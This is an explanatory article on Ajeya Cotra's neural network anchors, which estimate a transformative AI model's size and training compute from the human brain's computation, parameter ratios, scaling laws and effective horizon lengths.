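# Neural network anchors: estimating the size of a transformative AI model from the human brain

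## What it means for a model to be as large as a brain

The neural network anchors are three estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set them out in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). No such model existed to measure, so she based its size on the human brain, assuming that the trained model would run on roughly as much computation as a brain does.

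The phrase "as large as a brain" is ambiguous because it could refer to the number of connections in a brain, the amount of computation a brain does each second, or the years of experience that go into forming an adult brain. Artificial neural networks have a counterpart to each of these, and a network can be large by one measure and small by another.

### Neurons, synapses and firing

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to the count Carlsmith (2020) uses in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a companion study to Cotra's. Incoming signals change the voltage across the neuron's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down a long fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At a typical synapse,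 the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down.

Some synapses affect the receiving neuron more strongly than others, and neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's strength as a single number, the synaptic weight. Suppose a neuron has three incoming synapses with weights of 3, 2 and −2, and fires when the weights of the synapses receiving spikes add up to at least 4. If spikes arrive through the first two, the total is 5 and the neuron fires. If a spike also arrives through the third, the total is 3 and the neuron does not fire. The weights change over time with the activity of the neurons on either side of each synapse.

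Cotra puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 1e14 to 1e15 (1e14 is a hundred trillion), or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. A spike passes through each synapse about 0.1 to 2 times a second. At one spike a second, 1e14 synapses would carry 1e14 signals every second.

Counting a brain's connections falls far short of explaining what the brain does with them. The worm *C. elegans*, at the small end of the scale, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which biologists have had a map of since 1986. Carlsmith noted that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

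### Parameters, forward passes and tokens

Each layer of an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. If a single unit has the parameters 3, 2 and −2, as in the example above, and receives the inputs 0.5, 2 and 1, the result is 1.5 + 4 − 2 = 3.5.

That took three multiplications and two additions. Each is one floating point operation (FLOP), an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In a simple network, each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a layer of 1,000 units, each with 1,000 inputs, has a million parameters and takes about two million FLOP to run once.

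A forward pass is one run of the whole network from input to output. Language models handle text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and each token they read or write takes one forward pass. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, it uses about 3e9 FLOP per token and about 3e11 FLOP to write a reply of 100 tokens.

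Training starts with the same forward pass and adds a correction. The network predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve similar predictions. Each correction achieves very little, so training takes many of them.

### Three measures of size

The first measure is the number of stored connections, which are synapses in a brain and parameters in a network. This number indicates how much the system can store, but is only loosely related to how much computation it does. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters. GShard, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, has many parameters but uses only a small fraction of them in each forward pass. Cotra gives a range of about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass for typical architectures.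 She treats computation as the more fundamental quantity because it is easier to compare across designs.

Operations per second (FLOP/s) is a rate used to describe both models and the hardware that runs them, which causes some confusion. Carlsmith lists a V100 chip, which costs about $10,000, at 1e14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4e17. His best guess for the brain, around 1e15, lies between the two. Fugaku's figure describes the capacity of a machine, not the size of a model. The machine could perhaps have run a brain-sized model if it had enough memory and fast enough internal communication, and if anybody had known what program to run.

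The total operations used in training are measured in FLOP, not FLOP per second. ResNet-152, an image classifier, for example, needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of around 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade.

| Measure | Human brain | Network of GPT-2's size |
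|---|---|---|
| Stored connections | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses | 1.5e9 parameters |
| Operations per second | about 1e15 FLOP/s | about 1e10 FLOP/s at human reading speed |
| Total operations in training | about 1e24 FLOP from birth to age 32 | about 3e19 FLOP per 10 billion tokens, forward passes only |

The brain is roughly 100,000 to a million times larger than the network by the first measure and about 100,000 times larger by the second. By the third measure, the answer depends on how much text the network processes.

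### Subjective seconds

The table needs the phrase "at human reading speed" because the amount of computation a model performs per second of clock time depends on its hardware as well as its size. On faster chips, the same model processes more text and performs more FLOP each second without being any larger. Cotra therefore counts FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much as a human processes in one second. The word "subjective" does not imply that the model is conscious.

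The research group Epoch AI quotes her illustration in its 2022 summary of the framework. A person reads about 3 to 4 words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to read 3 to 4 words. If a model performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain and reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it goes through 1,000 subjective seconds every second, so it uses as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does.

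The same calculation works for real hardware. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* considers a typical language model of about 100 layers, each with at least two large multiplication steps that must run in sequence. At 100 microseconds or more per step, a forward pass takes at least 20 milliseconds, which allows about 50 tokens a second. If a token is roughly a word and a human reads 4 words a second, such a model goes through about 12 subjective seconds per real second. A network with GPT-2's parameter count would perform 1.5e11 FLOP/s at that speed, but it would still use about 1.2e10 FLOP per subjective second (4 tokens at 3e9 FLOP each).

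Reading speed is a somewhat arbitrary choice. People speak at about 2.5 words a second and type at little more than one, and a forecaster who used typing speed would estimate that running the model takes three or four times less computation per second. This difference matters little, because estimates of the brain's own computation differ by orders of magnitude.

### Why a forecaster needs a model size

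Earlier forecasters, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, put the weight on hardware: when would a computer as powerful as the brain become available? Both knew that someone would also have to find the software, and both had further arguments on that point. In an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that forecasts in this tradition tended to place human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought this too early because it underestimated the cost of finding the right program, given a computer able to run it. (The dates look less rash now. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the range under discussion as the late 2020s to the 2040s.)

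In machine learning the search for the program is the training run, and its cost depends on the size of the thing that runs:

training compute ≈ running cost × subjective seconds of training experience

The product leaves out the corrections, which add a modest constant factor. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which at human reading speed would take about 1e11 subjective seconds, or some 3,000 years. To process this text, a model that uses 1.2e10 FLOP per subjective second would need about 1e21 FLOP, while one that uses 1e16 would need 1e27.

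Training compute grows faster than model size because larger models also tend to need more training data. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in the computation needed to run a model raises training compute about a hundredfold. So if a transformative model turns out to need a hundred times less computation to run than she assumed, the training compute falls by a factor of around 10,000.

The estimate uses the human brain because it is the only system known to do the work a transformative model would need to do. The brain shows that some system with about as much computation is enough for human-level thought. Cotra judges that a model would be transformative if it were a "virtual human", able to do remote work as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. This supports the claim that a model as large as the brain could be sufficient, but doesn't establish that a model must be that large.

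Filan asked her why she had not extrapolated from AI's past achievements instead. She replied that nobody agrees on what to plot. One person counts the share of jobs that AI has automated, gets 0.1%, and concludes that the goal is a thousand years off. Another notes that AI can already handle vision, hearing and language, and expects the rest within a few years. Computation at least has a unit, although estimating the brain's computation in that unit also takes a lot of judgement.

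### Cotra's anchors and the views against them

For the neural network anchors, Cotra starts with the compute needed to run the model, which she puts at about ten times her central estimate for the brain to allow for human engineering being less efficient than evolution. She converts this into a parameter count, with a median of about 3e14. She then estimates how many data points the training would need from a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's size to its training data. The hard part was deciding how much experience makes up one data point, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. A language model gets feedback after every token, whereas a program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets a win or a loss to learn from. Her short-horizon anchor covers lengths from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor extends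 to about 1.7 weeks, and the long-horizon anchor to about 32 years. The median estimates of training compute are about 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP, respectively.

Three other anchors in the same report use the computation a human brain does in one lifetime, the computation all animal brains did during evolution, and a model that takes about as much computation to run as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

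Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, broadly favours the method, but he grants in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a model smaller than the brain-sized estimate could be big enough. He adds that the true requirement could also be higher, if the brain computes more than the estimate allows or has a better design than Cotra assumed. Some who reject the estimate think a model several orders of magnitude smaller than a brain would be enough. Others deny that the size of the brain tells us anything about the size of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors themselves and expected some new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant.

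Evidence could help settle parts of this dispute. Neuroscience can help establish how much computation a synapse performs and whether one parameter can stand in for it. Researchers can compare models with bees and mice as well as with people. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, while an ordinary network uses all its parameters on every pass, which affects what counts as a fair comparison. The models that companies have trained since 2020 also provide evidence.

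Cotra derived a date of around 2050 from her anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that date no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Such an error would have made the date wrong even if her estimate of the model's size had been exactly right, so the date is limited evidence about that estimate.

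## The view that a transformative model runs on about as much computation as a brain

Cotra estimates the size of a transformative model from the brain's computation. Her central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, reasoning that its synapses fire about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She multiplies this by ten to estimate that the model would use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, then divides by about 30 to get 3e14 parameters.

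Neither the ten nor the 30 is a measurement. An error in the ten affects the training compute estimate more, because it changes both the compute needed to run the model and the parameter count, and training compute depends on both. An error in the 30 changes only the parameter count and the amount of data that goes with it.

### Why ten times the brain

An estimate based on the brain's computation needs a factor for how well engineers in a given year use computation, compared with evolution. Without that factor, forecasters in 1980 and 2020 would both arrive at 1e15, because the brain has not changed. Both could be right only if forty years of research had not helped programs make better use of a given amount of computation. Cotra's factor for 2020 is ten. She told Filan that it describes a model that developers had to train in that year, and that their designs keep improving.

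Cotra started from the brain's computation and raised it about a hundredfold, because human designs tend to be worse than natural ones by roughly that factor. She then lowered the estimate about tenfold, because a useful model can do without some of what a brain does.

The reduction follows from what she means by transformative. In the interview with Filan, she defined it as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25. She thought a model somewhat less capable than a virtual human might be enough for that. It could be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others. The brain also evolved to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and a remote worker doesn't need all the abilities that took. Nobody has measured what share of the brain's computation a remote worker could do without, so the tenfold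 reduction is a guess.

For the other adjustment, Cotra thought the general arguments about engineers and evolution roughly cancelled out, and she gave weight to cases in which people had tried to build something that nature also makes. She told Filan that a tiny fraction of humanity has spent about a hundred years improving cameras, while evolution had billions of years for eyes and everything else. But engineers can plan ahead and copy what evolution has already found.

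### Human artefacts and natural ones

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report, had compared artefacts with their natural counterparts. He found that an artefact typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass to match its counterpart's performance. Manufacturing costs differed by a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Artefact and natural counterpart | Measure | Artefact compared with nature |
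|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | Energy used | about 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel, leaf | Share of sunlight converted | about 10 times better |
| Solar panel, leaf | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | about 10,000 times worse |
| Digital camera, eye | Overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
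| Machines and animals in motion | Energy used | about 100 times worse |
| V100 chip, brain | Operations per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |

These are rough calculations. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or an average of 120 to 180 watts. Christiano did not know how much power kidneys use, so he guessed half a watt from their share of the body's weight. By that estimate the machine uses some 300 times as much power as kidneys, a figure he rounded up in his summary. For solar panels, he converted the price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour and got a payback time of about 4,000 days, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. He thought this conversion might overstate evolution's advantage by as much as a factor of ten.

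Christiano's list is also biased in the other direction, because it leans towards functions that people have managed to imitate. He pointed out that for many organs, an artificial version that was a hundred times less efficient would be useless as a medical device, so hardly anyone has tried to build one. The typical gap across everything that nature makes could therefore be larger than his list suggests.

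The cases support some penalty. Christiano had expected the gap to be larger and less regular than it turned out. The cases are a weaker guide to how large the penalty should be for an AI model, because nearly all of them concern energy, mass or manufacturing cost. Cotra needed to know how many operations an artificial network requires to do the same thinking as a brain, and a comparison involving a kidney is relevant to that only by loose analogy.

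Comparing the energy efficiency of a chip and the brain does not show how much computation a transformative model would need. Christiano credited a V100 with 50 trillion operations a second for 300 watts and the brain with up to 1,000 trillion for 20 watts, which makes the brain about 300 times more efficient. He then cut the gap by about a factor of ten because the chip moves more data for each operation, it works at a higher precision than the brain probably needs, and 1,000 trillion was the top of his range for the brain. The remaining gap is only a difference in energy per operation. Even on a chip as efficient as the brain, a transformative model might take a tenth as many operations as the brain, or a thousand times as many.

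As further evidence, Cotra compared existing models with animals whose brains do about as much computation. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's long 2022 review of her report, doubted that her comparison of a StarCraft program with a honeybee had any clear meaning.

The factor of ten is best read as an informed guess with some support for its direction, and other guesses would have been reasonable. Starting from the same estimate for the brain, a forecaster who kept the hundredfold penalty but allowed no discount for a narrower set of skills would get 1e17 FLOP per subjective second. One who kept the discount but thought 2020's designs were as good as evolution's would get 1e14, a case that Cotra described to Filan. Since training compute rises about a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in the compute needed to run the model, the two forecasters' estimates of training compute would differ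 by a factor of a million.

Using a single factor also assumes that an artificial network needs ten times as much computation as a brain of equal ability, whatever the brain's size. But the factor might be small for simple skills and large for difficult ones, or the reverse. In either case, experience with small models would be weak evidence about the factor for a brain-sized one.

### How the penalty dates

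Photography and computing show how fast such gaps can close. A one-megapixel digital camera cost $10,000 in 1991, and Christiano estimated that modern cameras perform about 10,000 times better for the price. A Celeron processor from 2000 performed 500 million operations per second on 20 watts, several thousand times fewer per watt than a V100. He judged the real improvement to be closer to a thousandfold, or about tenfold every five years.

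Cotra accounted for later progress by lowering the training compute needed for a transformative model over time, instead of revising the model's size each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and that they actually became about 200% more efficient, which means efficiency tripled annually. If that rate held from 2020 to 2026, the compute needed to reach a given result fell about 730-fold, compared with about fivefold at the rate she expected.

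Training compute varies roughly with the square of the compute needed to run a model, so the 730-fold saving is equivalent to making the model 27 times smaller. If the whole saving came from smaller models, the 2020 estimate of 1e16 would fall to about 4e14, below Cotra's central estimate for the brain. That is an upper limit on the reduction in size, because better training data and training methods also save compute without shrinking the model. Still, 1e16 was an estimate for 2020, and Cotra did not intend it as the requirement for a model built now.

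### How wide the estimate is

Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation ranged from about 1e13 to 1e16 FLOP/s, with a long tail of higher values. For the transformative model, she raised the median by one order of magnitude and added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.

With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 100 of the median, and about 95% within a factor of 10,000. For a median of 1e16, those ranges are 1e14 to 1e18 and 1e12 to 1e20. Cotra's actual distribution was wider, because she added the two orders of magnitude to an existing spread.

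Cotra also chose the spread by judgment rather than deriving it from data. She told an early reader that she had aimed for about five orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way in training compute, on top of the uncertainty in the anchor itself. She divided this between model size and the scaling law according to which seemed less certain, and acknowledged that the division was somewhat arbitrary. She did not make the spread wider because giving much weight to very small models would make the neural network anchor start to overlap with her estimate from a single human lifetime, and giving much weight to very large models would make it overlap with her estimate from the whole of evolution.

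She reduced the probability of the lowest training costs before combining her anchors. She told Filan that if a transformative model could have been trained for a million dollars in 2020, somebody would very probably have trained one already. This argument depends on what companies would have noticed, and it is weaker at $30 billion, where she had no strong view about whether anyone would have tried.

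### From running cost to parameters

To estimate the training data, Cotra had to turn the running cost into a number of parameters. The two are linked by how hard the model works each parameter:

parameters = running cost ÷ (FLOP per parameter per forward pass × forward passes per subjective second)

In a simple network the first number in the brackets is 2. Convolutional networks, developed mainly for images, have higher values because they slide a small set of parameters across the whole picture and use each one many times per pass. Most of the designs above Cotra's range of 1 to 100 are pure image models, and she thought a transformative model would be more like a language model or a program that learns to act.

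This ratio is useful because it stays about the same as a design grows. If engineers double the computation in a forward pass of a simple network, they double its parameters too. Cotra could therefore apply the ratio from the networks of 2020 to a network thousands of times larger, provided it had a similar design.

The other number, forward passes per second, is up to whoever runs the model. A developer with enough hardware can run thousands of passes per second, and Cotra expected that training on very long tasks would require this because it would otherwise take too many years. To estimate the parameter count, she needed the rate at which a model keeps pace with a person, and she settled on 0.1 to 10 passes per second.

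She supports that range in several ways. If parameters are like synapses, the model should use each one about as often as a synapse carries a signal, 0.1 to 2 times a second. A model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up with human speech, reading and typing. Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots and the best video game players get close to 100 milliseconds. If each pass produces one action, matching these reaction times takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

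These arguments define a forward pass differently, as a round of synaptic firing, a word, or a movement. Their estimates agree to within a factor of 100, which is reassuring, but each could be wrong for a different reason. For example, a model that wrote ten tokens of private notes for every word it spoke would need about 25 passes a second to talk at a normal speed, which is above Cotra's range. If its computation per second were fixed, it would need to have fewer parameters.

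Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. With computation fixed at 1e16 FLOP per second, the model has between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. A few combinations of assumptions show how the parameter count varies within that range.

| FLOP per parameter per pass | Passes per subjective second | FLOP per parameter per second | Parameters at 1e16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1e17 |
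| 2 | 4 | 8 | about 1e15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1e15 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | about 3e14 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e13 |

The second row is a simple network running at human reading speed. Its ratio is close to 10, the midpoint of Cotra's range on a log scale. Astral Codex Ten used exactly 10 when retelling her argument and got 1e15 parameters, so summaries of the report don't all give the same number.

Cotra chose a ratio of about 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude), which gives a median of about 3e14 parameters. She expected researchers to raise the ratio where they could, because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. A ratio of 10 would give about 1e15 parameters, which in her scaling law requires only about two and a half times as many data points.

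Her expectation was reasonable, but developers may want to save computation as well as data. Mixture-of-experts designs let them store a great deal of knowledge in a model without using all of it for every token, which lowers the ratio.

Cotra used nearly the same ratio of computation to parameters for a much smaller model. To estimate the cost of training a program that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, Cotra assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters, or about 33 FLOP per parameter per second. So the ratio is a general rule for converting computation into parameters and isn't specific to the human brain.

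GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 1.75e11 parameters, so the median of 3e14 called for a model about 1,700 times as large.

### The range when both numbers are uncertain

The range of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters covers only part of Cotra's uncertainty about the size of the model, because it applies only if the computation needed to run the model is exactly 1e16.

For her actual distribution of parameter counts, Cotra simply took her distribution for the computation needed to run the model and divided every value by the same 30. The parameter count is therefore just as uncertain. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the middle two-thirds of the distribution runs from about 3e12 to 3e16 parameters, and the middle 95% runs from about 3e10, which is smaller than GPT-3, to 3e18.

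Dividing by a constant ignores the uncertainty in the ratio, but this makes little difference. The ratio's range of 0.1 to 1,000 spans four orders of magnitude, so if it covers 95% of the possibilities, the standard deviation is one order of magnitude. If the ratio also varies independently of the computation needed to run the model, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of 2. The 95% interval widens by about half an order of magnitude at each end, to roughly 1e10 to 1e19.

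The estimate is wide mostly because it is unclear how much computation the brain does and how an artificial network compares with it. Better knowledge of how networks use their parameters would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

### Why she did not simply count synapses

Cotra could have estimated the model's size more directly, by giving it one parameter for each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. This method requires no estimate of FLOP per second.

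Cotra preferred computation because it suits every kind of program as a measure. Deep Blue, for example, had learned parameters for matters such as how to weigh king safety against control of the centre, but it used nearly all of its computation to search through positions.

Starting from computation also leaves open how many parameters the model has. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* contrasts the neural network anchors with Cotra's genome anchor, which takes the same computation to run but has far fewer parameters. Astral Codex Ten puts the number at 7.5e8. Such a model would perform about 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter per second, roughly 400,000 times the ratio in the neural network anchors. Cotra conceded to Filan that it would be odd by machine learning standards. A forecaster who starts from synapses cannot describe such a model, because that method fixes the number of parameters at the outset.

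The two methods give very similar answers. Cotra's median of 3e14 is within a factor of about three of either end of the range for synapses, 1e14 to 1e15. This looks like two lines of evidence supporting the same estimate.

The estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain multiplies the number of synapses by the computation each one does. It assumes 1e15 synapses, each firing once a second and doing one FLOP per firing. Multiplying by ten for inefficient design and dividing by 30 for the ratio of computation to parameters gives a parameter count a third of the number of synapses. The two counts are close because the calculation starts from the number of synapses and the other factors happen to multiply to roughly one.

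The tenfold penalty accounts for much of this. If artificial networks use computation ten times less efficiently than brains do, they may well use their parameters less efficiently too, and someone counting synapses could fairly apply the same penalty. That would give 1e15 to 1e16 parameters, three to 30 times Cotra's median. She multiplies the computation needed to run the model by ten but not the synapse count, and the two answers would be further apart if she multiplied both.

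Cotra's estimate of model size and the one based on synapse count also diverge if the brain's computation differs from its central estimate. Astral Codex Ten gives Carlsmith's range for the brain as 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Multiplying by ten and dividing by 30, as Cotra does, gives about 3e12 parameters at the low end and 3e16 at the high end. If each synapse does far more than a few operations when it fires, or if much of the brain's computation happens inside its neurons, Cotra's method gives a larger model, while the estimate based on synapse count stays the same.

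## Training compute at short, medium and long horizons

The model in Cotra's central estimate uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and has 3e14 parameters. Cotra estimates the cost of training it with one formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model for one subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. A model of that size needs K × P^α data points, where K is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast that number grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.

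If K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, a model with a million parameters needs about 1.1e8 data points, which is K times a million to the power 0.8 (about 63,000). If the model is learning a game and each data point is ten seconds of play, training takes about 1.1e9 subjective seconds, or 34 years of play.

A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as many data points. It also uses ten times as much compute for each second it runs, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute. If the exponent α were 1 instead of 0.8, training would take 100 times as much compute, and if it were 0.5, about 32 times as much.

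Small changes in α have a large effect when extrapolating from existing models to a brain-sized one. At 3e14 parameters, raising α by 0.1 while holding K fixed multiplies the training data required by 28.

### How the need for data grows

Many results in learning theory imply that the number of examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to its number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Intuitively, each parameter is an unknown, and determining more unknowns takes more observations. For example, it takes two points to determine a straight line, which has two coefficients, and ten points to determine a curve with ten coefficients.

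Experiments by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave two other exponents, one for when text is scarce and one for when compute is scarce. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters. When text is scarce, a large model starts to memorise its training text and does worse on text it has not seen. To avoid this, data had to grow as P^0.74, so a model eight times as large needed about five times as much text. When compute is scarce and text is plentiful, they found it best to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the data as compute to the power 0.27, so data grew only as P^0.37 (0.27 divided by 0.73).

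In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how large a model must be to fit a given amount of data. They split datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into subsets of increasing size, and searched for the smallest model that could overfit each subset. Model size P grew as the data to a power between 0.5 and 1, so data grows as P to a power between 1 and 2. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) draws on these measurements and gives a reason to expect the exponent for data to be at least 1, because if a model had to grow faster than its training data, its developers could just store the data.

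These results conflict less than they seem to. Hestness and colleagues switched off the techniques that normally discourage memorising to find out how much a model of a given size could absorb. Forecasters want to know how much data a model needs to do well on new cases, which is closer to what Kaplan and colleagues measured. Cotra gave Kaplan and colleagues' work more weight and chose a median of 0.8 for α, with a wide spread.

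### Three bands of horizon length

The effective horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, and divided this range into three bands. Each band spans a factor of 1,000, and she treated every factor of ten within a band as equally likely.

| Band | Length of one data point | Median length | Example of a task | Median training compute | Weight |
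|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | Answering customer service calls | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 1e3 to 1e6 seconds (1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours | Deciding whether to invest in a new company | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 seconds (32 years) | 1 year | Writing a novel, with feedback only on the finished book | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |

She starts the long band at 8.8 hours, which must be a mistake. A band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about 65 days, but she gives a median of one year and says all three bands are equally wide. A start at 1e6 seconds (about 12 days) fits both statements, and Epoch AI's summary gives the same start.

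Each weight is the probability that the smallest sufficient training run, using 2020 methods, would need roughly the amount of compute estimated for that band. The three weights add up to 65%. Cotra gave 5% to the human lifetime anchor, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and the last 10% to the possibility that training would need more compute than any of her anchors predicted. Epoch AI's summary swaps the short and long weights, giving them 15% and 20% respectively, which makes its forecast of the compute needed somewhat higher.

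### Why one data point might last a year

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn. Professional players of the video games StarCraft and Dota typically train for a few years. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's Dota program needed 7,000. To take over a wide range of jobs, a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that researchers could hand-write a learning procedure that efficient.

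Cotra expected training to use meta-learning, in which a slow training procedure searches for a model that learns quickly by its own methods. To compare how well two candidate models learn, the trainer has to let both try to learn something. If the skill takes months to acquire, one comparison takes months of experience. Evolution seems to have selected brains in this way, with generations of several months or years, so she treated a horizon of that length as the default.

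She also saw several ways to shorten it. People can give immediate feedback on behaviour that pays off much later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps into a long decision. The long-range part of a task may also be easy to learn, in which case few data points need to be long.

Cotra illustrates this last possibility with an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and to keep walking left for 10,000 steps to collect a reward. Controlling the body is hard, but the feedback is immediate. "Keep going left" is a simple rule that the agent could learn from very few examples. If 999 of every 1,000 data points last one step and the other lasts 10,000, the average is only 11 steps. OpenAI's Dota program may be a real example. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but the program beat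 human players with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it was very good at close combat.

The average is very sensitive to how many long data points the model needs. If just 1% of the data points had to last a year, the average would be at least 3.7 days, well into the medium band. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest behaviours, the same share of the remainder to behaviours ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon length is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training compute differs between these cases by a factor of about 150,000, and she had no measurement for choosing between them.

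She gave the medium band the most weight because she thought such shortcuts would probably cut the default by two or three orders of magnitude, and were less likely to cut it by five or six.

### Does a longer horizon cost proportionally more?

The formula treats compute as proportional to H. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested part of this assumption in an artificial task. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions. At each step, an agent sees a randomly chosen handwritten digit and has to name it. The experimenters controlled how many later rewards the training algorithm counted when it evaluated an answer. Later rewards don't depend on that answer, so counting more of them, which means using a longer horizon, makes the feedback noisier, and the agent needs more examples to learn the same thing.

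The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If the fixed amount is 100,000 examples and each step of horizon adds 1,000, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the total from 101,000 to 110,000, or about 9%. In this example, doubling the horizon nearly doubles the total only when the horizon is much longer than 100 steps.

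Taken alone, this result lowers the estimate, because the horizon can lengthen somewhat with almost no extra compute. But the agent's actions don't affect which digits it sees, so it never has to explore, and useful feedback is never hard to find. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* notes that rare rewards could raise the requirement again. Rewards are very rare in a task that gives feedback once a year, so the experiment is weakest as evidence about the long-horizon band.

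The same research supports Cotra's broader assumption that the amount of training can differ greatly between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power of about 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the task, which corresponds to an α from 1.5 down to 0.25. The researchers did not trust these exponents enough to say whether they differ from 0.5, the value if model size and data grow equally.

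Later work has done more to improve the methods than to settle the numbers. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) says that reinforcement learning still lacks a guiding principle for predicting the results of larger runs. Its experiments show that one reason is the measure researchers usually report, the average score in a task, which does not extrapolate well to larger runs. A rating similar to the Elo system in chess does extrapolate well.

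### The sum for 3e14 parameters

With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the estimate for Cotra's median model goes as follows:

- 3e14 to the power 0.8 is 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5e14 data points.
- At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 6.5e30 FLOP for each second of horizon length.
- With the median horizon lengths of the three bands, this comes to about 2e32, 2e35 and 2e38 FLOP.

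These results are about 20, 7 and 2 times higher than the medians that Cotra published, so the constants need checking.

Cotra uses the figure of 1,700 in her estimate for the video game learner, which has 3e9 parameters and uses 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With a horizon of one hour, she gets 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million. Her printed calculation mistakenly also uses 1e11 as the number of parameters, which would give 4e26 FLOP. Her answer is right for 3e9 parameters, so 1,700 and 0.8 seem to be the constants she used.

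Another figure used for the brain-sized model is 1e13 data points, which would put K at about 26. GPT-3, which has 1.75e11 parameters and was trained on 1e11 subjective seconds of text, provides a rough check on both values of K. If one second counts as one data point, a K of 1,700 predicts 17 times as much data as GPT-3 had, and a K of 26 predicts about a quarter as much. A K near 100 would fit, though OpenAI may not have given GPT-3 the ideal amount of text.

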